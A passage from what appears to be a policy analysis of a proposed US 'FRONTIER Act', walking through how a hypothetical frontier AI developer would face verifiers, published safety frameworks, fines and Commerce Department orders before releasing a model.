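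President Trump would still have to sign any bill, unless two-thirds of each chamber voted to override his veto. Roll Call describes the White House as focused on voluntary standards and self-regulation. A bill that grants a narrow emergency power probably has a better chance with him than one that makes every company wait for approval.

### The example developer under the FRONTIER Act

Suppose the FRONTIER Act has passed as introduced, and Commerce has written its rules and licensed some verifiers. The example developer used more than 10^26 operations to train its model and is big enough to need a verifier.

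The developer must publish a safety framework before the 30-day countdown starts, so it can no longer avoid the Federal Trade Commission by saying nothing about safety.

Under Trahan's bill, a developer could still lawfully decline a request from CAISI to test its model. It would find it harder to refuse a verifier, which could see unredacted records and assessments at any time. Trahan's summary doesn't mention a right to run the model itself, so the rules for verifiers would have to settle whether they could. The developer couldn't object that giving a tester access counts as releasing the model, because the bill's definition of deployment excludes access given mainly for evaluation.

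If the records show that nobody has checked whether the model can help make a biological weapon, the developer has probably broken its framework and could be fined up to $1 million a day. The fine alone wouldn't stop the launch. But a company that only just qualifies for the top tier averages about $4.6 million a day in revenue, so the fine would be a serious expense for it, unlike the FTC's penalty for ignoring a 6(b) order.

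Suppose the developer did run the test, and on day 10 the verifier concludes from the results that the safeguards fail and that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The verifier must refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary by day 13. The Secretary notifies the developer and gives it a chance to fix the problem. If the developer doesn't fix it, and the Secretary issues a provisional order on day 20, the order can last until day 65. A final order could then add another 90 days.

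The developer could ask for a hearing or repair its safeguards. If it met the order's conditions by day 28, the Secretary would have to lift the order and the launch could go ahead on time. Releasing the model despite the order could cost the developer up to $10 million per violation per day, and a wilful violation would be a crime.

If the verifier finds nothing so serious, the developer publishes its report and releases the model on day 30, though no government official has tested it. A company with $1 billion in revenue over the past three years wouldn't need the verifier. It would instead have a yearly audit, which might come 11 months after the launch.
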